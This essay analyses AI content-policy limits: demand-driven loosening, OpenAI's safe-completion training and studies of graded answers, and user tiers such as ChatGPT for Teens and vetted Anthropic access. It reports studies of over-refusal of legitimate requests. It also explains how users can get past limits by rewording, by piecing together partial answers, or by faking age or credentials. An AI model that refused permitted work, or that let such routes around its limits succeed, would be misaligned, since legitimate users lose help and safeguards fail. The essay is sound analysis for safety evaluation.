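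The steps can add up quickly. Suppose a request at the current limit does 1 unit of harm on average, and each band of requests beyond it does 50% more than the one before. A provider that compares each new band only with the last one, and accepts any increase of up to 50%, will after five steps permit requests 7.6 times as harmful as those at the original limit. With a fixed ceiling of 3 units, it would have stopped after two steps, at 2.25 units.

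A provider also loses users immediately when its model refuses requests, but it can't see the harm those refusals prevent. Each time the limit moves, a new group of people falls just outside it, so the complaints continue.

According to the change log in OpenAI's usage policies, the company organised its rules for developers around an app review in March 2022. In October it stopped making developers wait for approval if they followed the rules, and in November it stopped requiring developers to register their applications. Within eight months, OpenAI had gone from checking applications in advance to monitoring them afterwards. The log does not mention complaints from developers or show what drove the changes. Four years later, OpenAI brought back some advance approval for services that give others direct access to its models.

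In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the columnist Mike Elgan (2026) argues that by launching a stricter version for teenagers, OpenAI admitted that it can switch off harmful features and that it keeps them for adults because they make money. The profit motive is plausible, but stricter rules for a 13-year-old are not evidence that the rules for adults are too loose, since some content is suitable for adults but not for children.

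Small loosenings may also be more common than the public record suggests, because a company wants people to know when it tightens a limit after a scandal but doesn't need to announce that a filter now lets slightly more through.

### The case against

Most of the largest documented changes tightened limits. Replika acted after a regulator's ruling, X after a worldwide scandal, and OpenAI against a background of mass shootings. The EU set its limit by law. When OpenAI planned a big loosening, it backed down. If demand near the limits were the main force on these policies, more of the large changes should have loosened them.

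Some loosenings also had a better justification than popularity. Anthropic's narrower biology filter for Fable 5, for example, let through many harmless questions. Correcting an over-refusal brings the system closer to its existing rules, while creep would change those rules or take the system past them. The two can look identical to a user, because in both cases a chatbot answers a question it used to refuse.

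A limit can creep looser overall even if it sometimes tightens sharply. For example, it could loosen by one band a year for five years, then tighten by three bands after a scandal. Newspapers would report only the tightening, but the limit would end up two bands looser than it began. Detecting this requires measuring the limit at the start and at the end, and policy announcements don't include those measurements.

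The case against is still stronger on the present record. Demand clearly puts pressure on content policies, and in Replika's case it probably reversed a tightening. But none of the nine changes clearly shows demand near the limits moving a limit past where it had stood before.

### Evidence that could settle it

Internal company records would be the most useful evidence of why a limit was loosened. A memo recommending a looser limit because refused users were leaving would support the demand explanation, while a memo listing harmless requests blocked by mistake would support the explanation that the company was correcting over-refusals. The leaks about OpenAI's erotica plan are the closest public example, but leakers often oppose the plans they disclose. These accounts describe the arguments against the feature in detail but include almost nothing on how many users OpenAI thought would want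 it. Court cases could make fuller records public.

Outsiders could look instead for limits that moved when no outside event had just occurred. They would need to decide in advance which events count, and to run an audit like AI Watchman with graded requests for fiction, weapons information and similar material, sent many times in each round. Suppose a relevant lawsuit, law, scandal or rival product turns up in 40% of two-week periods. On average, four out of ten policy changes would then follow such an event by chance, and at least eight of the ten would have to do so for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

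A provider could run a sharper test with its own data by recording, for each topic, how many users leave after a refusal and how many of the refused requests its written policy allows. If limits later loosen mainly where the provider refused many allowed requests, it has been correcting mistakes. If they loosen where many users left, even though the refusals followed the policy, demand is moving the limits.

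## Experiments with graded answers in place of flat refusals

A provider under pressure to move a limit can instead change what users get when they reach it. A graded response is any reply between full compliance and a flat refusal, such as a general overview or help with a safer version of the task. Social platforms did something similar by demoting content. OpenAI introduced a version for chatbots with GPT-5 in August 2025, and researchers have since tested how reliably models give such answers and how users react to them.

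### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's earlier models were trained to either answer a request in full or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this training with two requests for the same figures on igniting fireworks electrically from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the blunter one. The danger was the same in both cases, but the outcome depended on the wording, which a user can easily change.

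The fireworks question is a dual-use request, one whose answer serves both harmless and harmful purposes. Safe completion handles such requests by judging the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. To use it, OpenAI first had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing, which had told the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions. The new test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model can answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known ones. If a user says outright that they want to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if it would give anyone else the same general information.

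The training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. To make them, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt along with the relevant policy and has it choose one of three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- general guidance without working details, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it
- a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

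Another model with access to the policy filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the remaining prompts and trains on those examples, so the model has to learn to apply the policy without having it in the prompt.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and OpenAI scores each one. One scoring model rates safety, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between. Another rates helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering useful alternatives. The reward for answer i is the product of the two scores:

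rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

The table applies the formula to the earlier example of someone who asks how to open a particular lock without its key. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full step-by-step method | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General account of how such locks work | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a reason and a suggestion to call a locksmith | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
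| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general account gets the highest reward, so training pushes the model towards it. If the policy were stricter and the general account also scored only 0.2 for safety, its reward would fall to 0.12 and training would favour the refusal with a suggestion.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but their formula can reward small violations. Suppose the model adds one detail too many to the general account, raising h to 0.8 and lowering s to 0.8. The reward rises to 0.64 despite the violation. This happens whenever helpfulness grows by a larger factor than safety shrinks. Giving every violation a reward of zero would remove this incentive, but it would also penalise a minor slip as heavily as a bomb recipe.

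### GPT-5 compared with o3

OpenAI tested safe completion on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled its o4-mini model and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways, so GPT-5's results may not be due to safe completion alone. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic four times, and an AI grader rated the answers.

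GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference on other prompts.

Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table shows their verdicts, and its last row shows the results of a separate automated test on 620 biology prompts.

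| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged the more helpful of the two | 32% | 56% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: moderate or high harm, among unsafe biology answers | 42.7% | 14.7% |

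Serious failures were rarer with GPT-5 Thinking than with o3, because it gave fewer unsafe biology answers overall and a smaller share of them were serious. The last row alone doesn't show this, because it covers only unsafe answers. If o3 had kept all its serious failures and added enough trivial ones to triple its total, its serious share would also have dropped to about 14%. Rarer serious failures matter near a limit, where classifiers and models make most of their mistakes, because a mistake does less damage if the model leaves out the most dangerous details.

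Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the scale scores refusals. The AI grader gave a bare refusal 1 out of 4 and a reply that only offers safety education 2. In the controlled pair, safe completion raised the average score on malicious prompts by more than 1 point. A model could achieve most of that gain by adding safety advice to its refusals, without giving users more of what they asked for.

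The controlled comparison also found slightly more unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues say these extra failures were probably minor. Minor failures would be consistent with a reward that tolerates small violations, but one small increase isn't enough to confirm the cause.

A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) seems to contradict OpenAI's results. CCDH sent 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, and counted 63 harmful responses from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*). For example, GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note, while GPT-5 wrote one, according to Futurism.

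Both sets of results could be right. CCDH's prompts were about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Two thirds of OpenAI's were about illicit acts, and the rest covered sexual content, hate and sensitive information. The tests also used different older models for comparison. With only 120 prompts, a gap of 11 could easily be due to chance if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples.

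Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH also accused OpenAI of "trading safety for engagement". Safe completion could plausibly contribute to this, because its reward favours offers of further help, which invite the user to continue. For someone in distress, this invitation might be good or bad, depending on what the model offers to talk about.

OpenAI has kept the approach, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as the main measure on difficult safety prompts. The rate counts any reply that doesn't break the policy, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI therefore also checks how often the model refuses harmless requests, and reports that Astra does better than its predecessors on both measures.

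### Holding the task fixed while the intent changes

OpenAI's averages don't show whether a model treats related requests consistently. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people reviewed the final sets. Twenty models answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies.

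The study reports two measures of safety. Mean safety is the share of all replies that are safe. Triplet safety is the share of sets in which the replies to all three versions are safe. If two models each answer three sets, or nine prompts, and give three unsafe replies, both have a mean safety of 67%. But a model whose failures all occur in one set has a triplet safety of 67%, while a model that fails once in every set has a triplet safety of zero. In the study's tests, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

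Triplet safety was highest for requests for plans and procedures, and much lower for requests for explanations and troubleshooting. This complicates graded answers, because a model that withholds a procedure usually offers an explanation instead.

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the replies to dual-use prompts by type. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

| Type of reply to a dual-use prompt | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
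|---|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

The general answers, which closely resemble the middle option in OpenAI's training, were unsafe about as often as the direct ones. A general answer can still reveal a useful weakness, as when an overview of which parts of a lock tend to fail might help a burglar even without instructions. Giving a locksmith's phone number is concrete help, but it wouldn't make a burglary easier.

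Changing a direct answer into a general one may still help, despite the results in the table. Models may give general answers to riskier prompts and direct answers to safer ones, which would make general answers look worse than they are. The grading was also all or nothing, so an overview with one slightly risky sentence counted the same as a complete recipe. OpenAI's results suggest that failures can become less severe even when their number doesn't fall.

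The grader was probably too lenient. When people rated some of the same replies for harm from 0 to 3, their scores for dual-use prompts averaged 0.71 points higher than the grader's. These raters also disagreed with each other most on dual-use prompts, which suggests that it is hard to say where a partial answer becomes unsafe.

A model can identify the right kind of answer and still fail to give it. Uppaal and colleagues asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, although its original reply had included unsafe detail. A model can easily carry out a refusal once it has chosen one, but it has to keep a partial answer within the limit in every sentence.

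### How common are graded answers?

Using a refusal taxonomy, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* classified 17% of replies as full compliance and only 4% as partial compliance. The replies were to 200 prompts that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier had labelled unsafe: 132 from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful test requests, and 68 from the LMSYS chat log. The figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary dual-use questions, and for the worst requests a low rate of partial compliance is desirable. Some of the 16 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, also came out before safe completion.

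The 4% also leaves out many answers that were graded in a broader sense. A reply counted as partially compliant only if it delivered a recognisable part of what the user had asked for. If it gave substantial help with something safer, it counted as a refusal with an "executed alternative". These made up 39% of refusals, and refusals made up 77% of all replies, so about 30% of all replies were executed alternatives. Together with the partially compliant replies, they bring the share of graded answers to roughly a third. This figure is approximate because the AI judge agreed with people on only 83% of cases when it labelled executed alternatives.

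Partial answers also don't always result from caution. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts at several levels of risk. On dual-use prompts, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 refused every time, while DeepSeek R1 never flatly refused but often gave partial answers. Among models that seldom refused but often complied partially, only 32% of the 540 partial answers were labeled with a safety-related reason. Some of the others may have been incomplete because the model lacked further knowledge or gave a brief answer.

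Training may have discouraged partial answers in the past. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that six reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked vague partial compliance below every other way of declining. A developer that trained a model on such scores would push it towards flat or explained refusals. Multiplying helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI does, should have the opposite effect.

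### When the user explains a harmless purpose

A graded answer can start a conversation in which a user with a harmless purpose gets more help. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured this with 398 queries that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media and turns out to be taking a marketing course. An AI model played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 models. For each query, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose and counted how many the model supplied.

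The table gives results for five of the models. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the checklist. The last column gives the percentage of conversations with at least one harmful reply, both after the first reply and by the end of the conversations with clarifications.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the outset | Conversation with clarifications | Conversation without | Harmful: first reply → end |
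|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 7.9 → 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 | 4.3 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 31.4 | 18.1 → 51.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 52.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 49.6 | 9.4 → 65.0 |

The models could supply more than they did at first. Thirteen of the 14 supplied more of the checklist over a whole conversation than when the user stated the purpose at the outset. Some of this gain comes from length, because a conversation contains several replies and any of them can supply an item. A better comparison is with conversations of the same length in which the user never explained the purpose. GPT-5.4 supplied 65% of the checklist with clarifications and 43% without, so explaining the purpose added about 23 percentage points.

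Conversation length also explains part of the increase in harm, because a single harmful reply makes the whole conversation count as harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score of Qwen3-Next-80B's most harmful reply rose by 2.4 points with clarifications and by 1.8 points without them. Clarifications can make a model much more helpful with only a small increase in harm, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5.

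When the user explained the purpose of the request, the next reply covered about 16 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average, while complaining about the refusal lowered coverage to 7 points below average. Repeating the request with the harmless purpose added raised coverage about as much as explaining the purpose alone, but increased harm more than twice as much.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues also found that conversations that opened with a flat refusal ended about as harmfully as those that opened with a partial answer. They conclude that an early refusal has no lasting safety advantage. However, the models probably opened with refusals more often when the queries were more dangerous, and those conversations might have ended worse if the model had started by helping.

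All the simulated users were honest, so the study doesn't show how much a malicious user would gain by pretending the request was for a marketing course.

### How users react to partial answers and explanations

In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people each rated eight prewritten replies after reading the request and an assigned motive, either harmless or malicious. They liked full answers best, even when the motive was malicious. Partial compliance was the best alternative. It lowered every positive measure, including satisfaction and willingness to use the system again, by less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Explained refusals and offers of related help ranked between partial compliance and bare refusals.

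Unlike the partial replies OpenAI wants, the ones in this study were deliberately vague and gave no sign that the model was holding anything back. The study describes them as creating an "illusion of compliance". GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question, by contrast, first says that it can't give the detailed figures. It then refers the user to the manufacturer's data and certified equipment, and offers a circuit template without numbers.

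Participants rated a reply that hid its omissions as more transparent than a bare refusal. A provider that relied on user ratings could therefore end up rewarding concealment. The participants were also playing a role, so they didn't need the information and would never discover what was missing.

Explaining a refusal can help even when the model gives no partial answer, but the best figures come from Nahar and colleagues, who tested refusals based on missing or conflicting information, not policy. When 2 of 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When 4 of 18 were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

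An explanation might help policy refusals less, because "this could enable harm" may sound like an accusation, or more, if it tells the user how to change the request. Even in the best case, 1.91 is a poor score, and people who got a few explained refusals were slightly less satisfied overall than people who got none.

### Does grading relieve the pressure at the limit?

In the theory of strategic classification, people change a request when the gain exceeds the effort. Suppose a full answer is worth 8 to a user and rewording a request takes effort equivalent to 3. After a flat refusal, successful rewording would bring a net gain of 5, so the user tries. If the system instead grades its answers and gives a general one worth 6 straight away, rewording can add only 2, which is less than the effort, so the user stops.

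Graded answers work best for people who can use a partial answer. A general account of locks may give the novelist everything she needs for her burglary scene. The same account might be almost useless to the burglar, leaving him with nearly as much reason to keep trying as before. It may not help the locked-out homeowner either, unless the reply helps her find a locksmith.

Graded answers should also reduce complaints from people just outside the limit, since they get a partial answer rather than nothing when a slightly milder request would get a full one. The ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* support this as far as satisfaction goes, but they don't show whether people who get partial answers stop asking for more, because participants only rated prewritten replies and couldn't send messages of their own.

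#### Each step is a new edge

Graded answers can also make a full answer easier to reach. Suppose there are four steps between a refusal and a full answer, each worth 2 units of effort to the user, and a slight change of wording takes 1 unit and moves the reply up one step. The user can get the full answer, worth 8 units, for 4 units of effort. Under a flat refusal, slight changes might achieve nothing, and an elaborate disguise that takes 9 units wouldn't be worth it. Users can also tell from partial answers when they are getting closer, which they can't from a standard refusal.

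Uppaal and colleagues found evidence that the edges exist. Across the 20 models, a quarter of the sets of dual-use paraphrases produced both safe and unsafe replies. Another 21% produced only unsafe replies, and 53% only safe ones. So a user who rephrases a question a few times will sometimes get past the intended limit. The study didn't compare graded systems with systems that only refuse, and o3's treatment of the two fireworks questions shows that flat refusals have the same weakness.

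Kireyev counted retries after refusals, but there is no matching figure for how often users ask for more after a partial answer. That figure could be lower because more people are satisfied, or higher because a partial answer encourages them to ask for the rest.

#### Partial answers can add up

Even if each answer is limited, a user can combine several to learn more than one answer would provide. If a dangerous procedure has twelve essential details and the system treats any three as harmless, four conversations could supply all twelve, whereas a flat refusal on the whole topic would supply none.

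*Useless but Safe?* offers indirect evidence, because useful information clearly accumulated over its conversations, but it didn't measure whether harmful information did too. The usefulness score adds up the items from every reply, while the harm score records only the worst reply. Ten replies that are harmless separately but dangerous together would therefore get a low harm score.

Models can refuse a request because of the questions that came before it. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested eight models on 75 cybersecurity requests, some of them benign. When the researchers split the tasks into steps, compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, though two of the eight models became more compliant. Among replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. Compliance with benign requests also fell,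 from 199 of 200 to 180.

A compliance rate doesn't measure how much someone could piece together from the answers, though, and they can also spread their questions over separate chats or services. A better test would have experts read a whole series of partial replies and judge whether together they would enable the harmful act. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a partial version of this test. Simulated attackers adjust their approach after each reply, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of a fixed number of attacks. Astra did better than earlier models, but the test still judges each attack separately and doesn't assess what someone could learn by combining the replies from several attacks the model resisted.

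#### Users may not know what is missing

After a flat refusal, people at least know to look elsewhere. If a model silently leaves out an important warning or step, the user may believe the answer is complete and act on it. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, for example, could be worse off with a vague answer than with none.

The ratings give some support to only one of the possible harms from misleading answers, the risk that people mistake vagueness for openness. *Let Them Down Easy!* didn't test whether anyone later relied on an incomplete answer. The obvious remedy is for the model to say what it has left out, as GPT-5 did with the fireworks question. Users may like this less, because participants preferred vague replies to those that declined openly and offered related help, although the two kinds of reply also differed in content. Naming the omission also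 shows a determined user exactly what to ask for next. For most topics, honesty is worth this small drawback, since the user could have guessed from the question what was missing. For the most dangerous topics, the model can say that it has left out technical details without listing them.

#### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether graded answers change what people ask for, so the effect on bunching is still a prediction. Most of them used fixed prompts or simulated users, and in the rest, people only rated replies. Most of the evidence also concerns dangerous information, where the risk depends on the amount of detail. Sexual content made up 9% of OpenAI's test prompts but most of the flagged messages in the public chat logs. A toned-down sexual scene is also a graded answer, but someone who wanted the explicit version might find it as unsatisfying as a refusal.

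OpenAI could settle the question with its existing controlled pair of models, which differ only in their safety training and which human reviewers rated about equally safe. The company could randomly assign each model to half of a group of willing users for a few months and record how often they retried, reworded, asked for the missing details or left. If graded answers relieve the pressure on content policies, users who get them should make fewer further attempts to obtain the same forbidden material, counted across all their chats. Raters would also need to check what each user had obtained in total, because a user who stops asking may be satisfied with a general answer or may have collected everything in pieces.

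## Limits that differ by user: age tiers and vetted access

A provider can use access tiers, which are sets of limits that apply only to some users, instead of changing the reply. ChatGPT has stricter limits for teenagers, while Anthropic and OpenAI offer looser ones to vetted security professionals. X created a crude tier when it restricted Grok's image edits to paying users, since having a subscription doesn't show why someone wants an image.

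### How ChatGPT's teenage tier works

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It consists of settings, prompts and classifiers within ordinary ChatGPT, with no separate app or model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates they are under 18.

OpenAI had begun to estimate users' ages in January. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The estimate can change, so OpenAI may move someone from the adult version to the teenage one.

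In the teenage tier, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit first-person violent role-play even if it isn't graphic. Some of the company's new limits on weapons information apply only to teenagers. Support features include a study mode that gives hints instead of answers, and alerts that parents can receive if they have linked their account to their child's and a chat suggests serious danger.

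If a new estimate moves an adult into this tier, they can leave it by proving their age to an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an official ID. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Many of these adults mind the extra step less than having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot misjudged them, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

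Mistaking a minor for an adult can be harder to correct than the reverse. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the account holder can verify their age. A parent who learns that ChatGPT is about to treat their child as an adult therefore has to persuade the child to verify their age, and a teenager who wants the looser limits has little reason to agree.

Reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Suppose the system classes 12% of minors as adults, the rate The Decoder reported for an earlier stage, and 5% of adults as minors, an invented figure. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, 12 minors get adult limits and 45 adults get teenage ones, so adults make up about a third of the teenage tier. OpenAI could reduce that share by requiring stronger evidence before it moves anyone into the teenage tier, but more minors would then keep the adult limits.

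### Common Sense Media's test

In October 2026 the American advocacy group Common Sense Media published *ChatGPT for Teens*, an outside test of the tier by its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute had supported separate versions for minors in principle in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. But it now rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off the product until it was safe.

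The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, mostly on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. The prompts included 390 on mental health. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service.

| Result | Before launch | After launch |
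|---|---|---|
| Refused sexual and romantic role-play | Always | Always |
| Gave any crisis resource when needed | 77% | 74% |
| Named a hotline when a crisis resource was needed | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a trusted adult when a crisis resource was needed | 87% | 94% |
| Completed homework with study mode off | About 80% | 100% |

The poor rating therefore comes more from missing support than from forbidden content. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, eating disorders or sexual role-play. Its limit on violent role-play was less reliable. When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it declined, then began the scene in the next sentence. The romance filter caught "I want to kiss you" but missed "Are you cheating on me?", which ChatGPT answered as the user's partner.

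The before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the new tier, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. The fall from 77% to 74% is also small enough to be due to chance. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that OpenAI told Axios its own, larger data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period. If OpenAI was counting every time ChatGPT showed a hotline, the total could have risen just because more teenagers used the service.

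The sharpest dispute was about parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others for less, so the delay can explain only some of the missing alerts. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

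The most relevant test of whether tiers sort users correctly used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats on subjects such as starting puberty and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never moved an account into the teenage tier.

OpenAI told Fried that an age estimate can take up to two weeks, so a seven-day test can't show whether the system would eventually have caught these accounts. OpenAI also said the estimate deliberately relies on several signals, which is a reasonable precaution because an adult might type a child's homework question or write a story in a child's voice. But OpenAI said users get some extra protection while they wait, and the testers saw no sign of any. A teenager can therefore get at least a week of apparently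 adult limits by entering an earlier birth year, and might get another week by opening a new account.

Testers wrote all of these prompts, so they don't show what real teenagers ask for or whether the stricter limits change it. The institute also detected no difference between the answers given to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. A limit that suits one group is likely to be too loose or too strict for the other.

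### One model with two sets of limits

In professional tiers, users such as security researchers get strict limits until a company approves them, whereas ChatGPT gives people adult limits unless something suggests that they are young.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser ones, and organisations can apply for it through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Life sciences approval loosens the limits on professional research but leaves the other safeguards in place. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

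Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes where the line between the tiers lay in September. Fable could look for vulnerabilities in software but could not write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It sent requests for exploits to one of Anthropic's Opus models. It did the same with requests for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to try to break into its systems, and for research and development in the life sciences. Fable usually answered a student's question about cells itself.

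OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for security work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such programmes give AI companies new power, because the companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

Strict limits on the general tier can also let a company release a new model to the public sooner. According to Anthropic, waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months.

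### How often the general limit gets in the way

Anthropic has published several figures on its safeguards, but none is a false-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A low average can hide a complete block for one profession. If 2% of sessions involve biology and the filter stops all of them, biologists can't use the model, but the overall rate rises by only two percentage points.

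For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic presents this as a fall in false positives (harmless requests that the filter stops), but part of it came from a decision to permit searching for vulnerabilities. The 60% therefore reflects both better accuracy and looser rules.

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards hinder people doing legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When Fable's safeguards were triggered on a security task, an older Opus model finished it. On a benchmark of scientific research, the 5.2 versions were much closer, at 75.3% to 74.6%, a gap well within the margin of error Anthropic gave for an earlier round of the same benchmark.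 These scores are averages, and the losses are large on the few tasks where the safeguards intervene.

The 60% reduction, like the earlier 85% reduction in biology blocks, came from moving the limit for all users, so nobody had to prove who they were to benefit. A better filter is therefore the first thing to try, and vetting is most useful for requests that no filter can sort.

### Who remains at the general limit

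Some legitimate requests look the same as malicious ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could look just like a request for help making a poison, but is much more likely to be innocent if it comes from a drug company.

In theory, vetting moves many people with good reasons to a tier that can help them, so a smaller share of the people still refused at the general limit should have good reasons. Suppose the general limit blocks 1,000 requests, 980 of them legitimate and 20 malicious. A vetted tier then accepts 800 of the legitimate requests, along with 2 malicious ones from attackers who lie about who they are. That leaves 180 legitimate requests and 18 malicious ones. The malicious share has risen from 2% to 9%,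 but about nine in ten of the requests still refused are legitimate.

Whether the tier helps depends on how dangerous the answers are. Refusing one legitimate request counts as 1 unit of harm, and the table's first column gives the harm from answering one attacker. The total harm from each policy is in brackets.

| Harm from answering one attacker | Best single limit | Best policy with a vetted tier |
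|---|---|---|
| 20 | Answer everyone (400) | Answer only vetted users (220) |
| 100 | Refuse everyone (980) | Answer only vetted users (380) |
| 1,000,000 | Refuse everyone (980) | Refuse everyone (980) |

In the middle row, 800 legitimate users gain an answer and none loses one. Vetted access makes the most sense for risks of this size. In the last row, even two impostors are too many, which is a reason to keep limits on the most dangerous help even for approved scientists.

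In the first row, the vetted tier lowers the total harm but leaves the 180 legitimate users outside it worse off, because they would have received an answer under a single limit. Once most of the other honest users have moved to the vetted tier, attackers make up a larger share of those who remain, so refusing them all does less harm than answering. An independent researcher can lose access this way without having done anything differently.

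The example uses invented numbers and leaves out the cost of the checks. Anthropic could measure the real effect by randomly sampling the requests that Fable redirected before and after the programmes expanded, and having experts judge how many were legitimate. It would have to keep the filter fixed between samples, because a narrower filter would also redirect fewer legitimate requests. None of the published figures on Fable's safeguards separates the effect of the programmes from that of changes to the filter.

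The teenage tier sorts demand differently, because it doesn't direct a 15-year-old who wants a violent role-play to somewhere that will allow it. Its main benefit for other users is that OpenAI can set adult limits without designing them for 13-year-olds. OpenAI has used only part of that freedom, because it shelved its planned adult mode.

### Who qualifies, and who decides

With tiers, people can also get around a limit by lying about themselves rather than changing their request. In terms of strategic classification, how many people lie depends on how hard it is to do so. Entering a false birthday is easy, while posing as a hospital's security team takes forged documents or a stolen account. Stricter checks keep out more impostors, but they also require more from honest users and leave the provider, or a company like Persona, with more personal data to protect.

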